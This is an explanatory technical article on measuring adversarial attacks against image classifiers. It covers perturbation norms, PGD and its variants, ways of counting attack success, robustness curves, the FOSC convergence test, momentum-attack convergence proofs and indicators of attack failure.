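# Metrics for adversarial attacks: convergence, fair comparison, and the link between robustness and accuracy

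## What an adversarial attack does and how its success is counted

An adversarial attack is an algorithm that searches for a small change to an input that makes a machine-learning model err. In image classification, the usual setting, the attack takes a photograph that the model labels correctly and shifts the pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, so that the model gives a wrong label. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. They run attacks mostly to find out how robust a model is, meaning how much tampering it can take before its answers go wrong. When an attack fails, the model may be robust, or the search may have been poor. Researchers therefore have to measure the attacks as well, and their methods for doing so don't always give the same result.

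### Errors and small changes

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image represented as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and gives every possible class a score. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A loss function L measures how badly the scores fit the true label y. The loss is low when the model is confident in the right class and high when it isn't. The gradient of the loss shows how the loss responds to small changes in the weights or the input. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's weights to adjust them and reduce the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to change them and increase the loss.

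*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) discusses three definitions of an error. The prediction on the altered input may differ from the prediction on the original, from the true label of the altered input, or from the true label of the original. These definitions nearly coincide when the model is accurate and the change is too small to alter the true label. They can disagree on inputs that the model misclassified before the attack, which complicates counting successful attacks.

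An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular wrong label. Untargeted attacks are easier in theory, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that targeting each wrong class in turn can work better in practice. The two searches differ slightly because many untargeted attacks lower the score of the correct class, while targeted attacks raise the score of another.

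"Small" needs a definition too. Researchers measure the change, written δ, with one of four norms:

- ℓ₀ counts how many pixels changed at all.
- ℓ₁ adds up the absolute sizes of the changes.
- ℓ₂ is ordinary straight-line distance: square each change, add them up, take the root.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

The choice of distance can change which of two perturbations counts as larger. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 in a 784-pixel greyscale image, the size of an MNIST handwritten digit, is a change of 784 in ℓ₀, 78.4 in ℓ₁, 2.8 in ℓ₂ and 0.1 in ℓ∞. Flipping a single pixel from black (0) to white (1) is a change of 1 in all four. The flipped pixel is therefore the smaller change in ℓ₀, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, but ten times the larger one in ℓ∞. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, decline to say which distance is best and note that none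 of them matches human perception perfectly.

### One step of an attack

The attack that most others build on, or at least get compared with, is projected gradient descent (PGD). In the ℓ∞ version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write out, a single step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps and ∇ₓL is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function throws away the size of the gradient and keeps its direction, +1 or −1 for each pixel, so every pixel moves by the step size α in whichever direction raises the loss. Then comes Π, the projection. The attack has a perturbation budget ε, the largest change it may make, and Π pulls any pixel that has strayed further than ε back to the edge of what the budget allows. (The name says "descent" because the method descends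 on the negative of the loss.)

Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, the budget is 0.03, the step size is 0.02, and the gradient at that pixel stays positive. The first step moves the pixel to 0.52. The second would move it to 0.54, but the projection sets it back to 0.53. Every other pixel is updated at the same time. The attack then computes a new gradient at the changed image and repeats the process, often a hundred times or more. Under ℓ₂, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection applies to the change as a whole, not to each pixel separately. Many users also start from a random point within the budget. Taking just one step of size ε from the original image gives the older fast gradient sign method, which is quick but rather weak.

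In plain PGD, the user chooses the step size, and a bad choice can ruin the attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts the step size automatically. APGD starts with a step of 2ε and carries over some momentum from the previous step. If progress has stalled at a set checkpoint, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

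### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

PGD and APGD take ε as given and look for the worst error within it. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, call these fixed-budget attacks and set them against minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error. Side by side, the two problems are:

- fixed-budget: maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
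- minimum-norm: minimise ‖δ‖, subject to the model misclassifying x + δ

Carlini and Wagner's attack belongs to the minimum-norm family. It minimises the distance plus a penalty that drops to zero once the chosen wrong class has the highest score. Comparing the two families is awkward partly because a fixed-budget attack returns a yes or no for each image at one ε, while a minimum-norm attack returns a distance.

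Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they assume. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can send inputs and see the outputs. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) divides these into score-based attacks, where the attacker sees the class probabilities, and decision-based attacks, where the attacker sees only the predicted class. It also counts transfer attacks as black-box, though they need even less access. The attacker trains a substitute model, builds adversarial examples against it, and tries them on the target.

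A model that withstands every white-box attack should also withstand other attacks, since a white-box attacker has all the information other attackers have and more. But withstanding an attack that uses less information doesn't show that a model would withstand a white-box one. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that lost almost no accuracy under a transfer attack, although its true accuracy against adversarial inputs was 0%. The attack failed because the substitute model used to craft it had different adversarial examples.

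### Counting

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack with a given ε. Both have all the test inputs in the denominator.

Papers calculate attack success rate in different ways. For untargeted attacks, Dong and colleagues divide by the number of inputs the model originally classified correctly. Cinà and colleagues divide by all inputs and count an input that was already misclassified as a success at distance zero. If a model classifies 80 of 100 test images correctly and an attack breaks 40 of those 80, the success rate is 50% by the first count and 60% by the second. Robust accuracy is 40% either way, which equals clean accuracy times the share of attacks that failed by the first count (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). An attack that does nothing would score 0% by the first count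 and 20% by the second, so a bad classifier can make an attack look good under the second. Anyone who reports a success rate should state the denominator, and anyone comparing rates from two papers should check it.

A success rate does not measure how much an attack changed the image. *ASP* (Yu, Dong and Chen, 2018) compares two attacks on MNIST with nearly equal success rates, 99.0% and 98.9%. The first is the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD. The second is DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack that repeatedly steps towards the border between classes, treating it as flat each time. The basic iterative method's changes amounted to 13.64% of the image's total pixel value, four times DeepFool's 3.41%.

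The other common measure is distance. For attacks without a budget, Carlini and colleagues recommend the mean or median distance to the adversarial examples, because an attack that can change the input without limit should eventually reach 100% success, which makes its success rate uninformative. The median is the budget at which half the attacks succeed. A few extreme values barely affect it, but it is undefined for an attack that fails on more than half its inputs, so *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) has plots with no line where success stayed below 50%. The mean uses every input, so one image that needs a very large change can raise it considerably, and a failed attack has no distance to average unless a rule assigns one. Some papers use other names for the two measures. *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*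 (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) calls the measure that depends on ε "adversarial frequency" and the mean smallest distance "adversarial severity".

Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives the robustness curve, which some papers call the security evaluation curve. If d(x) is the size of the smallest successful change that an attack found for input x, and zero for an input that was wrong to begin with, the height of the curve is

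ρ(ε) = (number of test inputs with d(x) > ε) ÷ (number of test inputs)

Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy at ε = 0 and can only fall as ε grows. A minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve at once, since sorting the distances it finds is enough to draw it. With a fixed-budget attack, the evaluator has to search for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds on each input, typically by repeated halving.

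The term "robustness curve" comes from *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019), which plots error instead of accuracy, so its curves rise. The paper also defines a "margin curve", which considers only whether a small change can alter the prediction, so inputs that start out misclassified do not count as errors at ε = 0. A robustness curve is hard to interpret without knowing which norm was used. For a linear classifier, switching between ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ only stretches or squeezes the curve, but when the border between classes is curved, switching norms can also change the curve's shape. In one example, all points lie at exactly the same ℓ₂ distance from a parabola, and the ℓ₂ curve jumps from zero to one at a single ε while the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ curves climb in steps.

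A curve is more informative than one number at an agreed ε, though harder to put in a table, because both the number and the ranking of defences depend on the ε chosen. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) argues that measures at a single point miss properties needed for a reliable comparison. Dong and colleagues found that which of two defences was more robust could change with ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) moved ε away from the reference value of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, 17 defences shifted by at least five places under ℓ₂.

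### Why a weak attack makes a model look robust

The size of the change that an attack finds is an upper bound on the smallest change that fools the model. If an attack fools the model on some image with a change of size 4, the smallest change that fools it is 4 or less. It could easily be 1, in a direction that the attack never tried. Scionis and colleagues write this bound as d(x) ≥ ‖δ*(x)‖, where d(x) is the size of the change the attack finds and δ*(x) is the true smallest change.

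The same goes for robust accuracy. An attack's estimate can only be too high, because someone may yet discover a stronger attack, as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes. More data doesn't remove this error. Uesato and colleagues contrast this with ordinary testing, where the average loss on fresh inputs is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, whereas the loss under one particular attack is always biased towards making the model look safer than it is.

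*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given ε is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, a very common type. Nobody should therefore expect an efficient method that finds the true minimum, the smallest adversarial change, in every case. Exact answers are possible on very small networks, and they show how far an attack can be from that minimum. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used a verification program on MNIST networks with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. Where the program finished under ℓ∞, Carlini and Wagner's attack came within about 12% of the true minimum on average. In many single cases, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum.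 Marro and Lombardi took the best result from a pool of seven attacks and exceeded the true minimum by only 2.04% to 4.65% on average, again on small networks.

The largest errors occur with defences that hamper the search for adversarial examples without removing them. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built three stronger attacks that reached 100%. Uesato and colleagues broke several later defences with an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs. It reduced the robust accuracy of a defence called PixelDefend on CIFAR-10 from 75% to under 10%, and that of a denoising defence on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, from 75% to 0%. The usual cause of such errors is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients become useless to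 the attack but the adversarial examples remain. Adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images, held up better, and the stronger attack lowered its robust accuracy only somewhat from the original 47%.

A lower bound on robustness requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change within a given set alters the model's prediction, whatever algorithm searches for one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a loose certificate may fail to prove a model robust even when it is. The model's true robustness lies between what the certificate proves and what the best attack finds. Without a certificate, an attack's result is only evidence, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes that stronger attacks give stronger evidence.

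### Two attacks on five images

The table below compares two invented attacks, A and B, on five images that the model classifies correctly. Each entry is the size of the smallest successful change that the attack found for that image.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

At ε = 2, attack A succeeds on two of the five images (40%) and B on one (20%), but at ε = 5, B succeeds on all five and A on three (60%). A has the better median, 3 against 4, but B has the better mean, 3.6 against 3.8. The measures disagree because the two robustness curves cross, with A's lower at small budgets and B's lower from 4 up to 7. The median is the budget at which a curve passes 50%. The mean, when all the images start out correctly classified, is the area under the curve, so it includes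 the large budgets where A does badly. A paper introducing A could therefore show it ahead by accurately reporting the median and the result at ε = 2, and a paper introducing B could do the same with the mean and the result at ε = 5.

The last column keeps the smaller change for each image, and its mean is 3, lower than for either attack alone. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, argues for combining attacks image by image instead of picking the attack with the highest overall error rate. If 100 attacks each break a different one of 100 images, each attack alone has an error rate of 1%, but the combined error rate is 100%. In general, the combined figure is a lower bound on the true error rate.

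On image 4, attack A needed a change of 6, while B needed only 4. The table doesn't show whether A's search had finished, or whether more steps or another starting point would have brought its result down to 4 as well. People sometimes discuss this as "convergence stability", a term with no agreed definition that can mean either that a run has settled or that repeated runs give the same answer. Deciding which attack is better requires choosing an ε or a way of weighing all values of ε. The optimality score, for example, runs from 0 to 1 according to how close an attack's curve lies to the best that a whole pool of attacks achieved. As for the model, the results show that the smallest changes that fool it on the five images are at most 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, but not how many other images it got wrong before any attack. Some scores therefore combine robust accuracy with clean accuracy.

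## Mathematical tests of whether an attack has converged

An attack has converged once further steps no longer improve its result appreciably. An evaluator can check this by running the attack for longer, but that takes more computation, and a search that is stuck also stops improving. A test from optimisation theory needs only the attack's final image and the gradient at that image.

### Why the size of the gradient is not enough

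The slope is zero at the top of a smooth hill, so a gradient close to zero suggests that an unconstrained search has reached a peak, or at least a flat spot. A fixed-budget attack has to stay inside a ball, the set of all images within ε of the original. The highest loss in the ball often lies on the edge, where the gradient need not be close to zero because the loss would keep rising if the budget were larger.

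If an attack can change a one-pixel image by at most 0.1, and a change of δ gives a loss of 3δ, the loss is highest at δ = 0.1. The gradient there is 3, the same as at the start, so its size doesn't show that the attack has finished. *Frank-Wolfe Optimization for Symmetric-NMF under Simplicial Constraint* (2017), which is about factorising matrices rather than attacks, rejects the gradient's size as a test for the same reason. A better test is whether any move that the budget still allows would raise the loss.

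### The First-Order Stationary Condition

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, turned this into a number, the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC). They adapted it from the Frank-Wolfe gap, a measure that belongs to a 1956 algorithm for optimising under constraints. Let x₀ be the original image, xₖ the image after k steps, and g the gradient of the loss at xₖ. Then

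c(xₖ) = max ⟨x − xₖ, g⟩, taken over all x in the ball

The angle brackets mean the inner product, in which the two lists are multiplied pixel by pixel and the results added up. If the loss had slope g everywhere, moving from xₖ to x would increase it by ⟨x − xₖ, g⟩. FOSC is therefore the largest increase still available inside the ball, as estimated from the slope at the current image. It is never negative, because staying at xₖ gives an increase of zero.

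Finding that maximum looks like another search, but for ℓ∞ there is a formula. Split x − xₖ into (x − x₀) − (xₖ − x₀). The second part doesn't depend on x, so only ⟨x − x₀, g⟩ needs maximising. Each pixel can move by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others. The best choice is +ε where the gradient is positive and −ε where it is negative, which gains ε|gᵢ| at pixel i and ε‖g‖₁ in total. Writing δ for the perturbation xₖ − x₀ gives

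c(xₖ) = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩

The only expensive ingredient is a gradient at the final image. Under ℓ₂ the same argument puts ε‖g‖₂ in the first term.

Pixel by pixel, FOSC is a sum of terms ε|gᵢ| − δᵢgᵢ. None of them can be negative, since |δᵢ| is at most ε, so the sum is zero only when every term is. Wang and colleagues give two cases:

- g = 0, so the attack sits on a flat spot, which may be inside the ball.
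- δ = ε · sign(g), so every pixel has moved as far as it may in the direction that raises the loss.

A mixture works too, with some pixels at their limits and a zero gradient at the rest.

Suppose an image has two pixels, ε is 0.1 and, for simplicity, the gradient is (2, −1) at all three perturbations below. The first term is then 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3.

| Perturbation δ | ⟨δ, g⟩ | FOSC |
|---|---|---|
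| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.3 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.3 | 0 |

In the middle row, the first pixel has reached its limit and the second hasn't moved. The remaining 0.1 is what the second pixel would add by moving to −0.1. The gradient's ℓ₂ norm is about 2.24 in every row, so we can't use it to distinguish the finished attack from the one that hasn't started.

The formula omits the constraint that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. A white pixel can't get brighter, but if its gradient is positive, the formula still includes a possible gain of ε|gᵢ|. On MNIST digits, which are mostly pure black and white, FOSC can therefore stay above zero after the attack has converged. Taking the maximum over the range each pixel can actually reach fixes this.

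### Does a lower score mean a stronger attack?

Wang and colleagues trained an 8-layer network on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training and attacked its test images with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255. They sorted the attacked images into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with lower FOSC had lower accuracy and higher average loss, and both relations were roughly linear. This compares different images, so it doesn't show that a few more steps would have changed the network's prediction for any particular image with high FOSC.

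In 20 images tracked step by step, FOSC fell steadily towards zero, while the loss levelled off at widely different values. FOSC therefore has a practical advantage as a test of convergence because its target is always zero, whereas the maximum loss for a given image isn't known in advance, so there is no loss value at which to declare the attack finished.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained several networks on 20-step PGD examples, varying only the step size, from ε down to ε/8. They then attacked each network with PGD at the various step sizes. The networks trained with steps of ε/2 and ε/4 were the most robust. In the last round of training, the FOSC values of their adversarial examples clustered closer to zero than those of the other networks, while the loss distributions were almost identical for all the networks. When the researchers fixed the step size at ε/6 and varied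 the number of steps from 10 to 40, robustness and FOSC hardly changed. Twelve steps of ε/6 are enough to cross the ball from one side to the other.

The evidence is encouraging but rather narrow, because it comes from a handful of networks and uses PGD to measure robustness. It also doesn't show that training should always use fully converged attacks. Wang and colleagues got better results by stopping the attack on each image once its FOSC fell below a threshold, which they lowered from 0.5 to zero during training. On a larger network, this raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 45.8% to 48.7% compared with Mądry and colleagues' method, but lowered clean accuracy from 87.3% to 85.0%.

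### What a score of zero can hide

FOSC is a local test. For example, a one-pixel image might have a loss that dips in the middle of the ball and rises to 1 at the left edge and 3 at the right. An attack that starts to the left of the dip will climb to the left edge and stop there with a FOSC of zero. If the model errs only when the loss exceeds 2, the attack has converged but missed the adversarial example. *Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) explains that, on problems like this, the gap FOSC measures is generally unrelated to the distance from the global optimum.

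The test is much stronger if the loss is concave over the ball, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere, like a dome. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so the highest loss in the ball can exceed the current loss by at most c(xₖ). *Linearly Convergent Frank-Wolfe with Backtracking Line-Search* (2018) draws the same distinction between the well-behaved case, where the gap certifies how far a search is from the optimum, and other cases, where it only certifies a stationary point. Wang and colleagues prove that their training method converges, but assume an even stronger form of concavity around each image. Under that assumption, an image with a small FOSC has to be near the worst one in the ball. The loss of a neural network needn't be concave.

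FOSC also scales with the gradient. Multiplying the loss by ten doesn't change the model's predictions or the steps PGD takes, since PGD uses only the gradient's sign, but it multiplies FOSC by ten. In the two-pixel example, the perturbation (0.1, 0) would score 1 instead of 0.1. A score of 0.05 could therefore mean a nearly finished attack on one model and a barely started one on another. This also weakens the comparison of step sizes, since the networks' losses may have differed in steepness. Dividing FOSC by ε‖g‖₁ removes the dependence on scale, but the test then fails for a peak inside the ball, because the numerator and denominator shrink together and the ratio doesn't go to zero.

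The most serious problem is gradient masking. If g is zero, FOSC is zero whatever δ is. A model can be so confident in the right class that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, and the original image gets a perfect score. Reporting ‖g‖₁ next to FOSC helps, because a zero score with a sizeable gradient means that the pixels with a gradient are at their limits, while a zero score with no gradient may mean that the attack made no progress.

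Other kinds of masking push FOSC up. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, studied a form of adversarial training that pulls a model's outputs on the original and the attacked image together. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds. They measured accuracy with ten-step PGD and with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks:

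| Training run | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24.4% | 20.3% |
| Unstable | 28.7% | 10.4% |

The unstable network looks more robust than the other under PGD, but is about half as robust under AutoAttack. During unstable training, FOSC rose sharply while accuracy under PGD barely changed. The loss surface had become jagged, so the gradient kept changing direction and PGD couldn't converge. Li and colleagues take a small FOSC to indicate little gradient masking. This works for jagged surfaces but fails when gradients vanish, because FOSC is then small even though the gradient is masked.

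Finally, the formula applies only when the search is confined to a ball, so it tests fixed-budget attacks. A minimum-norm attack searches among the images that the model misclassifies, and that set has no simple shape. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses PyGRANSO, a general-purpose solver that can handle both kinds of attack. The solver has one tolerance for how much the solution violates the constraints and another for how far it seems to be from a stationary point.

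### Convergence proofs and momentum

FOSC measures convergence at the end of a single run, while a convergence proof gives a guarantee about an algorithm before it is run, provided that the loss meets certain conditions. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*, prove such a result for an attack that averages recent gradients and moves part of the way towards a corner of the ball chosen using that average. They show that the smallest Frank-Wolfe gap in a run of T steps is at most a constant divided by √T, so quadrupling the number of steps halves the bound.

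Their proof doesn't need a concave loss, but it assumes that the gradient changes smoothly, which they admit doesn't hold for neural networks in general. It also covers the best image in the run by this measure, while the attack returns the last one. In their experiments, the attack fooled an ImageNet model on all the test images after 4.8 steps on average. An attack can succeed well before it converges because the label changes as soon as the image crosses the border between classes, regardless of where the loss peaks.

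The best-known momentum attack is the momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM), from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017). It keeps a running total m of past gradients, to steady the direction of the search and carry it out of poor local maxima:

mₜ₊₁ = μ · mₜ + gₜ / ‖gₜ‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + (ε/T) · sign(mₜ₊₁) )

Here μ is a constant that sets how much of the past to keep, T is the planned number of steps, and Π is the same projection as in PGD. Long, Tao and colleagues point out in *On the Convergence of an Adaptive Momentum Method for Adversarial Attacks* (AAAI 2024) that this method had no convergence analysis. The usual proofs for momentum don't carry over, partly because the sign function and the projection interact. Those proofs also tend to require a momentum weight that only rises or only falls over time, while MI-FGSM keeps it constant.

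The sign function can prevent convergence even without momentum. Suppose the loss for a single pixel peaks at a change of 0.013 and the step size is 0.01. The attack goes from 0 to 0.01, overshoots to 0.02, then alternates between those two values forever. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem by rewriting sign(m) as m/|m|. MI-FGSM is then an ordinary momentum method whose step size at each pixel is proportional to 1/|m|. That step size can grow as m shrinks, but standard convergence proofs require it to fall.

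Their remedy is to never let the scaling factor 1/|m| increase during a run. They prove that if the overall step size also falls and the loss is concave, the loss at the average of all the images in the run approaches its maximum at a rate of 1/√T. They defend the assumption of concavity by noting that a successful attack raises the loss within a small neighbourhood, but this argument is weak because a loss that curves upwards can also rise there. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence for another variant of MI-FGSM, again only for concave losses.

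Long and colleagues change both the step and the momentum. Their attack, AdaMSI-FGM, follows the rule

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + αₜ · gₜ / (√vₜ + ξₜ) + βₜ · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁) )

For each pixel, vₜ is the average of the squared gradients so far, and ξₜ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Taking the sign of the gradient is the same as dividing it by its own current size, so every step is equally long. With division by a long-run average instead, a pixel's steps can shrink as its gradient fades. In the theorem, αₜ also falls roughly as 1/√t.

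The last term is the momentum, which repeats part of the previous move. Its weight is βₜ = sₜ₋₁ / (sₜ + 1), where sₜ = λ^(t/2) · ‖gₜ‖₁ and λ lies between 0 and 1. The weight can rise or fall with the gradient, so the proof no longer requires it to change in only one direction. Because λ^(t/2) keeps shrinking, the momentum approaches zero over a long run.

With these changes, Long and colleagues bound the attack's regret, which is the sum over T steps of the gap between the highest loss in the ball and the loss at each step. The regret grows no faster than √T, so the average gap per step shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. The proof requires a bounded gradient and a concave loss, but not a smooth gradient. A concave loss has no poor local maxima, and escaping those was one of the reasons for adding momentum.

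The experiments don't quite test the theorem either, because they use ten steps with a constant αₜ. On one network, AdaMSI-FGM reached a higher loss than the basic iterative method, which has no momentum and levelled off earlier. AdaMSI-FGM succeeded slightly less often than MI-FGSM in white-box attacks on each of four ImageNet models, for instance 96.5% against 99.3%. But its examples transferred better to three adversarially trained models, with the largest gain from 11.0% to 16.4%.

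## Signs of failure in the record of an attack run

An attack run produces a loss, a gradient and a predicted class at every step, in addition to the final image that FOSC tests. Most evaluators discard this record once they have counted the successes. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) uses it to find mistakes in the attack. The paper defines six yes-or-no checks, called indicators. Each detects one way an attack can fail on a model that isn't robust, and each has a suggested repair.

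Their attack lowers a loss that is small when the model outputs the class the attacker wants. For an untargeted attack, this is the loss from the previous sections with its sign reversed. So in this section, an attack makes progress when its loss falls.

### Missing and misleading gradients

Attacking thousands of images wastes computation if the gradient is useless, so Pintor and colleagues first run two checks on ten randomly chosen images. They flag a problem if even one of the ten fails a check.

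The indicator for unavailable gradients is positive if the gradient at the original image is exactly zero, or if the software returns an error while computing it. An error usually means some part of the model isn't differentiable. JPEG compression, which some defences apply to every input, is an example because it rounds numbers. The usual fix is to run the model normally but compute the gradient as if that part left its input unchanged. If the gradient is zero because the model's confidence has rounded to exactly 100%, the evaluator can attack the raw class scores instead of the probabilities.

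Zero gradients also occur in models with no defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks to tell whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot, then ran 20-step PGD on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles. For one standard 20-layer network, the same rounding made the gradient zero at the first step on all 1,000 images. When they trained the same type of network on a larger dataset that included ambiguous marks, the first gradient was zero on only 23 of the 500 filled bubbles. At that rate, a random sample of ten filled bubbles would contain no zero gradients about 62% of the time, so a check on ten images can easily miss a fault that affects a minority of inputs.

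A gradient can also be non-zero and wrong. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence based on filtered transformations, includes a stricter check. It moves the image a tiny distance η forwards and backwards along a random direction v, measures how the loss changes, and compares the resulting slope with the one that the gradient g predicts:

[ L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv) ] / 2η ≈ ⟨v, g⟩

With ten directions per image, the mismatch was mostly between 0.001 and 0.01, and the median gradient length was 1.67. A random direction in an ImageNet photograph of about 150,000 values is almost at right angles to the gradient, so with a gradient of that length the slope along it would typically be only about 0.004. The mismatch is therefore reassuring only if it was measured as a fraction of the slope rather than as an absolute difference.

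The indicator for unstable predictions detects a loss that jumps around so much that its gradient is no guide to where the loss is lower. It compares the loss L₀ at the image with the losses L₁, …, L₁₀₀ at 100 random points within an ℓ₂ distance of 0.001:

V(x) = min( 1, the average of |(L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀| )

The indicator is positive if V is at least 10%. As an example with only four neighbours, suppose L₀ is 2.0 and the neighbours' losses are 2.1, 1.8, 2.5 and 1.6. The relative differences are 5%, 10%, 25% and 20%, so V is 15% and the indicator is positive for this image. The suggested fix is to average the loss over many random variations of the input, or over the defence's own random choices, and follow the gradient of that average.

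Pintor and colleagues chose the threshold using nine models. V averaged 41% on a defence that makes the loss surface very rough and 100% on one that transforms images at random, but about 3% or less on the others. Any threshold between 10% and 30% would have separated the two groups. They chose the low end because they considered missing a flawed evaluation worse than questioning a sound one.

The paper's definition is inconsistent, though. The text specifies an ℓ₂ ball of radius 0.001, but the pseudo-code changes each pixel independently within an interval 0.001 wide. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, these changes add up to an ℓ₂ distance of about 0.016, sixteen times the stated radius. Anyone reusing the 10% threshold should check which version their code implements.

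A positive result doesn't show what causes the instability. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plots the loss surface of a new defence and finds it extremely spiky. Holding the defence's random choices fixed made the surface much smoother, but a significant local minimum remained. Averaging over the randomness would therefore have solved only part of the problem.

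Researchers also disagree about what unstable gradients mean. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares CIFAR-10 networks trained by reinforcement learning with networks trained by supervised learning. During PGD on a supervised network, the gradient direction changed little between steps, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means an identical direction. The direction was less stable in the network trained by reinforcement learning, and the paper concludes that this makes the network more robust. But unstable gradients are also a common reason for PGD to miss adversarial examples, which is a reason to try an attack that averages out the instability before claiming robustness.

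### Adversarial examples that the attack throws away

PGD can find an adversarial example and then move away from it. If the image is misclassified at step 30 but classified correctly at step 50, the last step, a program that returns only the last image will report a failure. Pintor and colleagues call this silent success. Their indicator is positive if the last image isn't adversarial but an earlier one was.

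They found this fault in the PGD implementations of the four most widely used Python libraries for adversarial attacks: Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. The fix is to keep the best image found so far and return it at the end. This adds almost no computation, since the attack already runs the model on every intermediate image to compute gradients. Of the six indicators, only this one is conclusive for an individual image, because a positive result means the attack has already fooled the model on that image.

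AutoAttack has a related fault. If it finds no adversarial example, it returns the original image instead of the altered one. This is harmless when the evaluator only wants to know whether the attack succeeded, but it prevents them from testing the altered image on a different model.

The problem persisted after the paper came out. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, note that the standard implementations in Foolbox, CleverHans and ART don't check for success during the run. This can lose a successful adversarial example, and it wastes computation. On the twelve robust models they tested, successful PGD attacks needed a median of two or three steps to fool the model. AttackBench, described by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, avoids losing successes by recording the best adversarial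 example found within the query budget instead of the last image.

### Has the loss levelled off?

The indicator for incomplete optimisation measures whether an attack was still making progress when it stopped. Let Bₜ be the lowest loss found up to step t. This can only fall or stay level, so an attack that zigzags without improving doesn't appear to be making progress. For a run of n steps, the indicator computes how much of the total improvement came in the last ten:

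D(x) = (Bₙ₋₁₀ − Bₙ) / (B₀ − Bₙ)

The indicator is positive if D is at least 1%. Suppose the best loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5 over the whole run, and from 0.53 to 0.50 in the last ten steps. Then D is 0.03/1.5, or 2%, so the indicator is positive. The suggested fix is to use more steps or a larger step size.

D has two advantages over FOSC. Multiplying the loss by ten doesn't change D, and D needs no formula for the set of allowed images, so it also works for attacks whose constraints aren't a simple ball. But D depends on where the run started, so a poor starting point can make an unfinished attack look finished. If the best loss in the example had started at 5.0 instead of 2.0, the same last ten steps would give 0.03/4.5, or 0.67%, and the run would pass.

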